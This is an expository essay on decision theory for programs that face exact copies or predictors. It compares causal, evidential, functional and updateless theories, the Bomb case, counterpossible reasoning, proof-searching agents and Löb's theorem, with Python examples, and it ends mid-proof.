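The matching premise does not follow from the outputs being equal. Suppose both runs defect. A causal decision theorist agrees that anyone who saw one run defect could infer that the other did too, but thinks that if this run had cooperated, the other would still have defected, leaving this one with 0. Someone who accepts the matching premise thinks that both would then have cooperated, and that this run would have got 2.

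### What each theory calculates

Under CDT, the agent treats the copy's choice as something its own act cannot affect. Let q be the probability that the copy cooperates. With the payoffs from the world program above, the expected utilities are:

- Cooperate: 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q
- Defect: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Defecting is better by 1, whatever probability q the agent assigns to its copy cooperating. The agent may realise that it is about to defect, conclude that its copy will too, and lower q to 0. Cooperating then yields 0 and defecting yields 1, so it still defects.

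Under EDT, the agent uses the probability of the copy's choice conditional on its own. Given that the agent cooperates, the copy certainly cooperates, and given that it defects, the copy certainly defects. The comparison is 2 against 1, and the agent cooperates. (This assumes that the agent gives both of its acts some probability.)

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third way to calculate. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's 2010 *timeless decision theory*, in which an agent also chooses as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation it runs. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

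In each theory, the agent chooses the act a that maximises an expected value:

- EDT: E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is utility, ACT is the agent's physical act, and x is what the agent has observed. P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The operation do(X = a) sets X to a and recomputes only what lies downstream of X in the graph. So a CDT agent sets its physical act, while an FDT agent sets the output of its decision function. In the last formula, FDT(P, G, x) is the name of a variable in the agent's model. The agent can use this name without knowing the variable's value. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on quining to show that a model can refer to itself in this way.

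They draw the graph for Newcomb's problem. Adapted to two copies, it looks like this:

```
          output of the decision function
               /                 \
              v                   v
       this run's act       the copy's act
               \                 /
                v               v
               this run's payoff
```

An agent that follows FDT sets the top node, which determines both its own act and the copy's. The payoff is 2 if it sets the node to "cooperate" and 1 if it sets it to "defect". An agent that follows CDT instead sets the node for this run's act and cuts the arrow leading into it. This doesn't affect the copy's act, so q is the same in both lines of the CDT calculation.

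EDT and FDT give the same numbers here, but they differ when two things are correlated without any shared function. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A standard EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, while CDT and FDT agents smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the two kinds of link with a pair of calculators. If working calculators in Paris and Tokyo both add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336, and they would agree on any other sum too. But if both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. They call the link between the calculators' answers *subjunctive dependence*. FDT counts only links of this kind, which include ordinary causal ones.

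Functional decision theory (FDT) takes the graph as given, so the agent must either be told that one node determines both its own act and its copy's, or work this out, for example by proving that the two programs are equivalent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such links from observation and experiment may be the largest open problem for FDT.

CDT also needs someone to supply its graph, a point Yudkowsky made in defence of timeless decision theory and Abram Demski repeats in a reply posted under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). CDT does have some advantage here, because Judea Pearl has worked out in detail how to infer causes from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. But Demski doubts that causal links are always easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself would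 always see the simulation make the same move it does, and might find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two run on separate computers.

### Whether an agent controls its distant copy

Suppose the two runs are in separate simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard, and receive exactly the same inputs. Their computers are so far apart that no signal could travel between them before both have chosen. Whatever one run writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. They couldn't make the whiteboards differ even for a large reward, because any trick one run tried, the other would try as well. An agent that wants certain words to appear on the distant whiteboard can therefore reliably get them there by writing them on its own.

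Supporters of the matching premise see this as a kind of control, even though nothing passes between the rooms. They think an agent that reasons "even if my copy cooperates, I do better by defecting" is considering an outcome that cannot happen. They also object that if q is 0.01, a CDT agent values cooperating at 0.02, although an agent that cooperates against its exact copy is certain to get 2.

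Code and input settle the copy's output in advance, and they settle the agent's own output in the same way. If this means that nobody can control the copy's output, then a deterministic agent doesn't control its own act either, and there is no point in asking what it should do. Anyone who thinks such an agent makes choices needs another reason to deny that it controls the copy.

Causal theorists have such a reason: the agent's choice causes its own act but not the copy's. They can also explain why cooperators end up richer. On their view, a cooperator has better options than a defector, though it chooses the worse of them. A defector's copy also defects, so the defector could get 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. A cooperator's copy also cooperates, so the cooperator could get 3 by defecting or 2 by cooperating.

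Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, takes the causal side. In his version, two clones each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. He grants that clones who stay silent fare better than clones who confess. But he thinks the question is what one particular clone should do, and he answers that she should confess.

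In Newcomb's problem, causal theorists often say that the predictor rewards irrationality. That is harder to maintain here, because there is no predictor, and a defector's options are worse only because a program just like it is defecting. Still, this doesn't refute CDT. Both sides agree about what every run returns and earns, but they disagree about which supposition an agent should use to compare its acts.

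If an agent doesn't know which of the two runs it is, CDT can recommend cooperation, but only if the agent cares about a payoff that may belong to its copy. Suppose the agent wants world() to return a high value, and world() returns the payoff of the run in the "mine" position. If the agent is that run, cooperating lowers the value by 1. If it is the other run, cooperating raises the value by 2. With even odds, cooperating raises the value by half a point on average, and this calculation uses only causal effects. But if the agent wants a high payoff for itself, whichever run it is, defecting gains it 1 in either position.

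### The Bomb case

MacAskill tries to show that FDT has absurd consequences with a case in which an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent to see which box it would take. If the simulation took Right, she put a bomb in Left, and otherwise she left that box empty. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see a bomb in Left and will burn to death if it takes that box. The predictor also left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

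Under FDT, the agent takes Left. It reasons that if its decision function returned "Left", the simulation would also have returned "Left", so the box would be empty and the agent would save $100. MacAskill finds this worse than the most implausible recommendations of CDT and EDT, which both recommend Right here. He thinks any decision theory should respect *Guaranteed Payoffs*, his principle that an agent certain of each option's outcome should choose the best option.

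Demski replies that we should judge a way of choosing by its expected results before the agent sees the boxes, using the probabilities given in the problem. An agent disposed to take Left pays nothing and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning, while an agent disposed to take Right always pays $100. On these figures, the disposition to take Left is better unless the agent values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. Demski compares someone who sees the bomb and complains about this policy to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and then called the bet irrational.

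The comparison with the gambler is imperfect because he can no longer withdraw his bet, while the agent facing the bomb can still take Right. Demski's argument shows that it is good to be disposed to take Left. It supports taking Left now only if the agent should still act on that disposition after learning that the unlikely case has happened.

Another commenter asked what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, its input differed from the agent's, and the two need not return the same output. The agent should then take Left when the box is empty and Right when it sees a bomb, and this commenter thinks that updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, leads to the same choices. The case is a problem for FDT only if the simulation also saw a bomb. But then an agent that sees a bomb can't tell whether it is the simulation. Even so, if it cares only about what happens to itself,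 it should take Right, because the simulation ends either way and the real agent would burn if it took Left.

Even if Bomb refutes FDT, it does not refute cooperation with a copy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent knows only what its own choice implies about the copy's. In Bomb, it has read a note about what the other run returned, and to evaluate "Left" it must suppose that the note is false. One can accept the matching premise when the copy's choice is unknown and reject it once the agent has learned that choice. EDT works this way, and an agent that follows it cooperates with its copy and avoids the bomb.

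Schwarz gives a milder case of the same kind. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children, even though he can be quite sure that he exists whatever he does.

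### Supposing that a function returns what it does not

If agent() returns "defect", then to evaluate cooperation under FDT, the agent has to suppose that the same function returns "cooperate" on the same input. This is impossible, just as it is impossible for 6288 and 1048 to add up to something other than 7336. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT relies on counterpossibles, and say the theory's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of them.

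Schwarz argues that the problem is more serious than they allow. Mathematicians do reason from false suppositions, such as that there is a largest prime, and derive contradictions from them. But they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If agents reasoned this way, they could conclude that if FDT recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, box 2 would be empty, but also that it would contain a million dollars, or a round square.

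He adds two more technical worries. After making the supposition, the agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic. But elementary arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so the agent's degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. It is also unclear whether, when we suppose that the function returns something different in this problem, we may hold fixed what it returns in other problems. If we may not, an agent could choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation.

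When MacAskill imagines the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is false, he imagines one with no atoms or electrons, because the laws of nature depend on mathematics. Imagining such a world doesn't help an agent that is trying only to work out what its copy would do.

Schwarz asks why the agent can't instead suppose something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem". Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines having a different decision function. They point out that the agent must then also imagine every predictor of its actual function responding as if that function had changed. The same applies to copies. If the agent supposes that it is a cooperator but leaves the copy's code as it is, the copy still defects. If it supposes that the copy changes too, it has assumed that the copy's choice matches its own.

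In defence of FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people reason sensibly about unproven mathematical conjectures, even though each is either necessarily true or necessarily false. They add that an agent only needs to answer a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's own function had a different output. The comparison with conjectures fits an agent that has not yet worked out what it will do, because its own output is then like an open conjecture. It is less helpful when the agent already knows. In their example, an FDT agent is almost certain that it will take one box in Newcomb's problem, but it still has to evaluate taking both.

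Demski admits that the difficulty would seem damning if another theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. A program that follows EDT may be able to prove what it will do, and then it can't condition on doing anything else. CDT involves supposing a different physical act, and Demski thinks that if physics is mathematical, this also means supposing a mathematical falsehood.

Schwarz would not accept this about CDT. When we ask what would happen if someone took one box, he says, we imagine an ordinary situation in which that person's decision function returns "one box". This works well for people, but there is no such situation for a fixed deterministic program on a fixed input. A causal theorist can imagine different code, or a fault in this one machine that changes its output. Such a fault would leave the copy's choice unchanged, so the agent defects, as CDT recommends, but the agent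 isn't deciding whether to have a hardware fault.

### Advice about which program to be

Many arguments for FDT are about commitments. Suppose an agent that follows CDT learns on Monday that someone will copy it on Tuesday and that it will play against its copy on Friday. On Monday it would choose to bind itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the commitment and both would then cooperate, raising its payoff from 1 to 2. If it first hears about the game on Wednesday, it won't bind itself, because it can no longer affect the copy.

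Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. They object to CDT because its followers would want to stop using it in future problems of this kind but would still use it in those already under way. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this consequence. They reason that it may be rational to take a pill that makes one act irrationally, if someone pays enough for it, but that the resulting acts are still irrational.

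The two sides may be answering different questions. MacAskill distinguishes a standard for which acts are right from a procedure for making decisions. He reads CDT and EDT as standards for acts, and thinks that FDT, as its authors mostly defend it, is advice about which procedure to use. He prefers to apply CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and everything else. On this view, defecting is the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it may still be right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what sort of person one is.

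Demski objects to separating procedures, policies and acts. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. In many of the disputed problems, a CDT or EDT agent that could choose a procedure for later use would choose FDT, while an FDT agent would keep FDT.

Which decision procedure is best also depends on the world in which the agent will use it. If someone punishes agents for following FDT, it is better not to follow it. Schwarz would rather build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. If each copy values the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating is worth 4 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, while defecting is worth 3 and 2 respectively. Such agents cooperate without assuming anything about whether their choices match. But the original question was about agents that care only about themselves.

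One can also read FDT as a theory of commitment rather than a theory of which acts are rational. On this *commitment reading*, an agent makes one general commitment as early as possible to act from then on in whatever way it would have been best to commit to. It then cooperates with later copies of itself. It also takes Left in the Bomb case, as an unlucky consequence of a commitment that was very likely to benefit it. This reading doesn't require believing that an agent can influence a dead predictor. A causal theorist could agree that the commitment was worth making and still call the final act irrational, and the remaining disagreement would be partly about the word "rational".

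The commitment reading works best when both runs descend from one agent that could have committed before the copying. But equivalent programs need not have a common origin. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species on different sides of the universe that independently arrive at the same decision theory. A commitment by one species could not cause the other to make the same commitment. An agent that follows CDT would therefore see no benefit in committing to cooperate with such a counterpart, however early it was asked. The case for cooperating then has to rest on the matching premise itself.

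## Deriving the link to a copy by proof

An agent that accepts the matching premise still has to find out which other programs its output matches. FDT leaves this to whoever draws the graph. In 2009 and 2010, Wei Dai, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov worked on how an agent could do it given only its own source code and the code of the world program. Their agents work out what follows from returning one output rather than another, and discover any copy that matters in the process, without looking for copies first.

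### Computational and logical consequences

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considers a decision algorithm with source code S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output string Y. Dai asks what difference it makes whether S returns Y or some other string Z on input X. The algorithm can't choose by running S, because the question is what S should be.

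Some of the differences are easy to trace. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y instead of Z, and one can follow the effect through the rest of the run. Dai calls these differences *computational consequences*. In the Newcomb program that calls agent() twice, the contents of box 2 and the number of boxes taken are both computational consequences of what agent() returns.

Another program might never call S but instead call S′, which has different code but always returns the same output as S. The choice of output for S then affects this program too. Dai calls this wider class of effects *logical consequences*.

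To get from programs to the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that contains S. The agent may not know which program that is, so it has a list of programs P1, P2, P3 and so on that it cares about, and a utility function U over the ways they could run. Write E for one complete description of how all of them run. For each possible output Y, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over these descriptions, and it returns the Y with the highest value of

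Σ P_Y(E) × U(E), summed over all E.

This is updateless decision theory (UDT) in its first form. It is "updateless" because the agent does not first use X to rule out some of the programs. A program that never calls S with input X, and whose run doesn't otherwise depend on the answer, makes no difference to the comparison, so the agent can ignore it without setting its probability to zero. (A later version chooses a whole policy instead of a single output.)

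The distributions P_Y come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which estimates how likely each consequence is. Dai leaves open how the subroutine does this, which is the hardest part. So an agent using this form of UDT should take account of programs equivalent to itself, but the theory does not include a method for recognising them.

### An agent that searches for proofs

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev replaces the mathematical intuition with a search for proofs. His agent uses a fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It has the source code of agent() and world(), and it does the following:

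1. It goes through all proofs up to some maximum length.
2. It keeps every theorem of the form "agent() == A implies world() == U", where A and U are particular numbers.
3. It picks the theorem with the largest U.
4. It returns the A in that theorem.

"Implies" has its ordinary meaning in logic here. The whole statement is false only if agent() returns A and world() doesn't return U. It is therefore true whenever agent() returns something other than A.

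In the Newcomb program with two calls to agent(), the agent easily proves that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and returning 2 yields 1,000. Neither proof depends on how agent() works. The agent compares the two numbers and returns 1.

The agent avoids an infinite regress because it never runs world() or itself. It mechanically checks a finite number of proofs and then stops. If it finds no theorem of the right form, it needs a default, for which Slepnev suggests a random action or zero.

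The search would take far too long in practice. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of 20 symbols, and useful proofs are much longer. Slepnev suggests that a more realistic agent might check proofs it gets from elsewhere, such as books on game theory. He wanted to show only that a deterministic program with perfect knowledge of its own code can still compare several options.

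### Why the theorem it acts on comes out true

The agent that returns 1 in Newcomb's problem has also proved a statement about what happens if it returns 2. Since it never returns 2, that statement has a false premise, and anything follows from a false premise. One might therefore worry that the agent could have proved that if it returns 2, it gets a billion dollars.

Suppose the theorem with the largest U is "agent() == A implies world() == U". The agent then returns A. The record of a finished run can serve as a proof of its output, so the formal system can prove that agent() == A, and therefore that world() == U. If world() returned some other number V, the system could prove that too, from the record of that run. It would then be inconsistent, because it would prove that world() returns two different numbers. So if the system is consistent, the agent gets the utility in the theorem it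 acts on.

This settles Newcomb's problem. The agent has found a theorem with a payoff of 1,000,000, so it acts either on that theorem or on one with a higher payoff. In either case, world() returns the payoff stated in the theorem. Because this world() can return only 1,000,000 or 1,000, it returns 1,000,000, and the agent must have returned 1. If there were a short proof that returning 2 yields a billion, the agent would return 2 and get 1,000, and the formal system would be inconsistent.

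The argument applies only to the theorem the agent acts on. As a commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out, an agent that proves "agent() == 1 implies world() == 5" and "agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000" will return 2 and get 1,000, but the proofs don't show that it would have got 5 by returning 1. A theorem about an act the agent doesn't take may be true only because the agent doesn't take it. Such theorems can mislead an agent that hasn't found a proof of what its best option is worth.

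Nesov explains in *Controlling Constant Programs* why the options still look like coherent possibilities to the agent. Suppose the agent could prove both "agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000" and "agent() == 2 implies world() == 2000". It could then prove that agent() does not return 2 and, with a slightly longer proof, that returning 2 yields a billion. If the length limit allowed this longer proof, the agent would return 2 and the proof system would be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent and the limit is high enough, the agent finds at most one consequence for each act.

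The agent can't use the same reasoning to conclude that it will return 1 and then derive absurdities from the supposition that it returns 2. The reasoning assumes that the formal system is consistent, which, by Gödel's theorem, the agent cannot prove within the system.

This partly answers Schwarz's objection that everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If agent() returns 1, everything does follow from "agent() == 2", but the agent can't derive everything from that statement until it can prove the statement false. The agent also doesn't have to believe anything false, because all its theorems are ordinary if-then statements, and they are all true if the formal system proves only truths.

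It matters that the agent relies on proofs and not just on true statements. The same commenter imagined an agent that follows Dai more closely, by asking a subroutine for the probabilities of such statements. It faces this world:

```python
def world():
    return 1000 if agent() == 1 else 5
```

Suppose the subroutine gives 99% probability to "agent() == 1 implies world() == 1" and to "agent() == 2 implies world() == 5". The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent did not return 1, yet the agent gets 995 less than it could have. So a mathematical intuition can't be judged only by how much probability it gives to true statements. An agent that searches for proofs would easily find the theorem that returning 1 yields 1,000, and then it could not end up with 5.

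### A predictor with different code

Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor runs the differently written agent2(), looks like this in Python:

```python
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return box2
    return box1 + box2
```

To take the prediction into account, the agent needs to prove that the two programs return the same value. Here is a simple pair of programs for which it can do so. The function theorems() stands for the proof search and returns, in a fixed order, a list of all pairs (a, u) for which there is a short enough proof of "agent() == a implies world2() == u", where a is 1 or 2.

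```python
def agent():
    action, utility = 2, -1
    for a, u in theorems():
        if u > utility:
            action, utility = a, u
    return action

def agent2():
    best = [-1, 2]
    for pair in theorems():
        if pair[1] > best[0]:
            best = [pair[1], pair[0]]
    return best[1]
```

Both programs go through the list and keep the pair with the largest utility. But agent() stores the action and the utility in separate variables, while agent2() stores them in one list, in the opposite order. Renaming variables therefore cannot turn one program into the other.

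Before the loops start, `best` contains the same two numbers as `utility` and `action`. If this is true before a round of the loop, it is also true after that round, because both programs compare the same new number with the same old one, and then either both replace their stored values or neither does. So it is still true when the loops end, and both programs return the same action. This proof doesn't depend on what `theorems()` returns, so it doesn't show whether that action is 1 or 2.

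The agent can now work out what its choice is worth:

1. agent2() == agent(), by the proof just given.
2. So box 2 contains 1,000,000 if agent() == 1, and otherwise nothing.
3. Suppose agent() == 1. Then box 2 contains 1,000,000 and world2() returns the contents of box 2. So agent() == 1 implies world2() == 1000000.
4. Suppose agent() == 2. Then box 2 is empty and world2() returns 1,000 + 0. So agent() == 2 implies world2() == 1000.

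If the length limit is high enough for these proofs, theorems() includes the pairs (1, 1000000) and (2, 1000). The agent then returns 1, by the consistency argument above. So does agent2(), and world2() returns 1,000,000. Nesov calls the two implications together a *moral argument* for returning 1, because an agent is justified in acting on them once it has proved them.

The same method gives sensible results for predictors that are not copies. If the predictor runs always_one(), the agent can run that program too, see that box 2 is full, and prove that it does better by taking both boxes. If the predictor runs 3 − agent() and fills box 2 when the result is 2, the agent proves that it does better by taking one box.

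A causal theorist can accept every line of the proof, but wants to know what the agent would get if it acted differently while agent2()'s output stayed the same. The proof doesn't show this, because it keeps line 1 under both suppositions. So an agent that chooses by such proofs already follows the matching premise, and the proofs give no independent argument for it.

### Control without a fixed location

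Nesov also considers a version in which the agent is told how the world uses its action:

```python
def world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
    if action == 1:
        return box2
    return box1 + box2
```

world3() takes the output of agent() as its input. It describes the same problem as world2(), but writing it this way makes it easy to treat the action as the only thing the agent controls and the prediction as part of the background. Nesov calls this *explicit dependence bias*. He proposes putting the call to agent() back into the program, so that the program takes no input, and having the agent work out all the dependencies from scratch.

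For this reason, he prefers to say that the agent controls a constant program. If we replace each call to agent() with the full code of agent(), nothing in the world program is marked as the agent's choice. The world program does not need to call agent() at all. It could instead run two equivalent programs, agent2() for the prediction and agent3() for the action. An agent that can prove all three equivalent will choose as before.

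Nesov calls this *ambient control* and the corresponding theory ambient decision theory (ADT). The agent starts out "nowhere and everywhere" instead of acting on the world from one given place, and part of its task is to discover where its output makes a difference.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* explains that proof search has an advantage over drawing a graph, because nobody has to locate the agent in advance. To draw the graph, one must first recognise every copy of the agent, however well its code is disguised. If a proof about what happens when the agent cooperates reaches a definite outcome, it will take every copy into account, wherever it is.

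A discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) makes the same point about the world program as a whole. If the world program's code is scrambled, the agent can recover the original problem as long as it can prove the two versions equivalent.

### When the agent finds no proof

Suppose someone has scrambled agent2() so thoroughly that the shortest proof of agent2() == agent() is longer than the agent's limit, and that agent2() runs too long for the agent to find its output directly. The agent can still prove that returning 1 yields the contents of box 2, and that returning 2 yields the contents of box 2 plus $1,000. But neither statement gives a definite number, so the agent above returns its default, 2, unless it finds some other theorem of the right form.

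An agent that also accepted comparisons would do no better. It could prove that for each possible value of agent2(), returning 2 yields $1,000 more than returning 1, so it would take both boxes. A follower of CDT reasons the same way. But agent2() is equivalent to the agent, so it also returns 2, and box 2 is empty. The agent gets only $1,000 because it couldn't prove the equivalence.

So the agent's choice depends on how the programs are written as well as on what they return. A commenter on Slepnev's post thought this might be a flaw, because two world programs that compute the same function should present the same problem. The reply was that world() takes no input, so it computes just one number. The agent's task is to influence that number, so it needs to know how the program defines it.

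Slepnev also objects to the length limit in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calling it a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines its value. Without the limit, the agent would have to search infinitely many proofs before choosing, so it would never choose. He therefore gives the agent an oracle that determines whether any given statement has a proof.

Soares and Fallenstein use such an oracle in a similar algorithm, which goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the algorithm starts with a payoff of 3. It finds no proof that either action yields 3, since the copy makes the same move. It then moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates, assuming no misleading proof leads it to another action. No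 real program can always tell that a proof doesn't exist, but Soares and Fallenstein want to define the best action, not to compute it quickly.

Even with an oracle, the agent can act only on proofs that exist, and when payoffs depend on chance, there may be no proof that an act leads to a particular payoff. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, so neither act has a certain payoff. If the world program contains these probabilities explicitly, we can have it return the expected payoff instead. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, and the agent can prove both. But this doesn't help if the agent is unsure about a mathematical fact, such as whether two programs are equivalent, because the proof search doesn't assign probabilities to such facts, as Dai's mathematical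 intuition was meant to.

### Splitting the agent into three modules

Since an agent without the proof of equivalence chooses as CDT recommends, one might define a follower of CDT as an agent that never looks for such proofs. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a proposal from 2012, does this by splitting the agent into three parts:

- The *Simulator* takes a program without input and runs it for up to a certain number of steps. It either finds the program's output or leaves it unknown.
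- The *Correlator* takes the source code of two programs and looks for a short proof that their structures are similar enough for them to return the same output.
- The *Executive* divides time between the other two, tries to get them to prove a moral argument, and returns the best action found.

The Simulator and Correlator can use each other's results. If the Simulator finds that A() returns 5, the Correlator can treat A() + B() as 5 + B(). If the Correlator proves that A() = B(), the Simulator can work out a line such as "1 if A() == B() else 2" without running either program.

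An agent with all three parts follows UDT or ADT, and one without the Correlator follows CDT. The CDT agent divides its computing time equally among the functions in the world program and runs each of them. If a function takes too long, the agent treats its output as an unknown variable. In world2(), the output of agent2() becomes the variable x. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility under some probability distribution for x, which is taking both boxes whatever the distribution.

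A commenter asked whether this agent picks one call at random as "myself" when the world program calls the same function twice, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma program given earlier. The author replied that in this case even a CDT agent knows that it influences both calls, so it cooperates, and in the corresponding version of Newcomb's problem it takes one box. To represent a separate opponent, the program has to give the second function a different name, even if its code is the same.

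That makes the definition an odd fit for CDT as philosophers understand it. Causal theorists care about whether one act causes another, which doesn't change when a programmer renames the second function. A CDT agent also defects against a copy it knows to be equivalent, whereas the agent in this proposal defects only because it lacks the part that would prove the equivalence. The definition describes what a CDT agent does when its copies have different names, but gives a different reason.

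The author also suggested that running programs and comparing source code might be enough to recognise every correlation, but the commenter objected with an example. Suppose the agent is too weak to run either f() or g(). It should still be able to prove that f() + g() equals g() + f(), but the two functions may have nothing in common, so comparing their code won't help. The usual way to prove this is with a theorem prover, which has rules such as "the order of addition doesn't matter".

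In reply, the author tried to derive that rule by comparing code. Define addition as a program P that repeatedly adds 1:

- P(m, 0) = m
- P(m, n + 1) = P(m, n) + 1

The programs A(m, n) = P(m + 1, n) and B(m, n) = P(m, n + 1) both return m + 1 when n is 0, and both results go up by 1 whenever n does. A and B therefore have the same code when written out, so P(m + 1, n) = P(m, n + 1). The author uses this to rewrite P in a form that treats m and n alike, and concludes that P(m, n) = P(n, m). To apply this result to f() + g(), the Correlator treats "x + y" and "y + x" as two programs that it has proved equal, and substitutes f() and g() for x and y.

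This works, but much of the objection still holds. Inferring that A and B are equal because they have the same step-by-step definition requires mathematical induction, one of the main rules of a theorem prover for arithmetic. The author also admitted that the Correlator would have to run and compare arbitrary pieces of code, not just those in the world program. For instance, A and B appear nowhere in f() + g(), so someone has to think of them first, just as a mathematician has to think of a useful lemma.

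## Proofs about oneself that make themselves true

An agent that chooses by searching for proofs can make a theorem true by acting on it. Suppose it finds a proof of "agent() == 2 implies world() == 0" and therefore returns 1. The statement is then true because agent() does not return 2. This can do harm because a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 often lets a formal system prove such statements.

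### Löb's theorem

Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence that means "this sentence is provable" is in fact provable. Löb showed that it is, and his theorem covers many other sentences too. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which uses the theorem to get programs to cooperate, states it for any formal system S that includes Peano arithmetic (PA). Write □P for the arithmetical sentence "there is a proof of P in S". Then:

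If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

The sentence □P → P means that P is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this sentence only when it can also prove P.

The proof relies on three facts about provability:

- *Necessitation*: if S proves A, then S proves □A.
- *Axiom K*: S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- *Axiom 4*: S proves □A → □□A.

It also needs the diagonal lemma, which gives a sentence L that S proves equivalent to □L → P. In other words, L means "if this sentence is provable, then P". Now assume that S proves □P → P. Then S proves each of these lines:

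1. □L → □(□L → P), from the definition of L, by necessitation and axiom K.
2. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 1 by axiom K.
3. □L → □P, from line 2, since axiom 4 gives □L → □□L.
4. □L → P, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. L, because L is equivalent to line 4.
6. □L, from line 5 by necessitation.
7. P, from lines 4 and 6.

This resembles an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", which seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb's version replaces "true" with "provable", so the argument stops at line 3 unless S proves □P → P.

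Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows. Let P be 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that S does not prove 0 = 1, or equivalently that S is consistent. If S proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

The same difficulty arises for agents that reason about their own knowledge and beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. In logics of knowledge, □P means "the agent knows P", and □P → P holds for every P because an agent can know only truths. Löb's argument then proves every P. In logics of belief, □P means "the agent believes P", and the logics assume only that the agent doesn't believe contradictions. That assumption is □P → P for a contradictory P, so Löb's argument proves a contradiction. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid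 this.

### A program that returns 1 because it can prove that it does

In *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, asks what the following program returns. This is a shortened Python version. The function proves() searches all proofs up to a length limit nmax, and the program obtains its own source code by quining.

```python
def main():
    for x in (1, 2, 3):
        if proves(f"main() == {x}", nmax):
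            return x
    return 0
```

The program returns 0 if there is no short proof that it returns 1, 2 or 3, and it isn't obvious why such a proof should exist.

Suppose for now that there is no length limit, and let P be "main() == 1". If there is a proof of P, the program finds it and returns 1. S can prove this from the code, so S proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, S proves P. The program therefore finds a proof of P and returns 1.

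To account for the limit, Slepnev repeats the proof of Löb's theorem but replaces "provable" with "provable in at most n steps", using larger values of n for later steps. The smallest value must be large enough to allow the proof of the self-referential sentence, and all must be below nmax. If nmax is large enough, the program returns 1.

The program returns 1 and not 2 only because it looks for a proof of "main() == 1" first. A proof of "main() == 2" would not guarantee that the program returns 2, because the program might already have returned 1. If we swapped the two numbers in the code, the program would return 2.

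### The choice between $5 and $10

Here, it doesn't matter which number the program returns. But suppose an agent must choose between $5 and $10:

```python
def world():
    if agent() == 5:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "agent() == 5 implies world() == x, and agent() == 10 implies world() == y". It stops at the first one it finds and returns 5 if x is greater than y, and 10 otherwise. Let P be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0, and suppose the agent looks for a proof of P, up to some very high length limit, before it considers any other values of x and y. Leaving the limit aside again, S can reason as follows:

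1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
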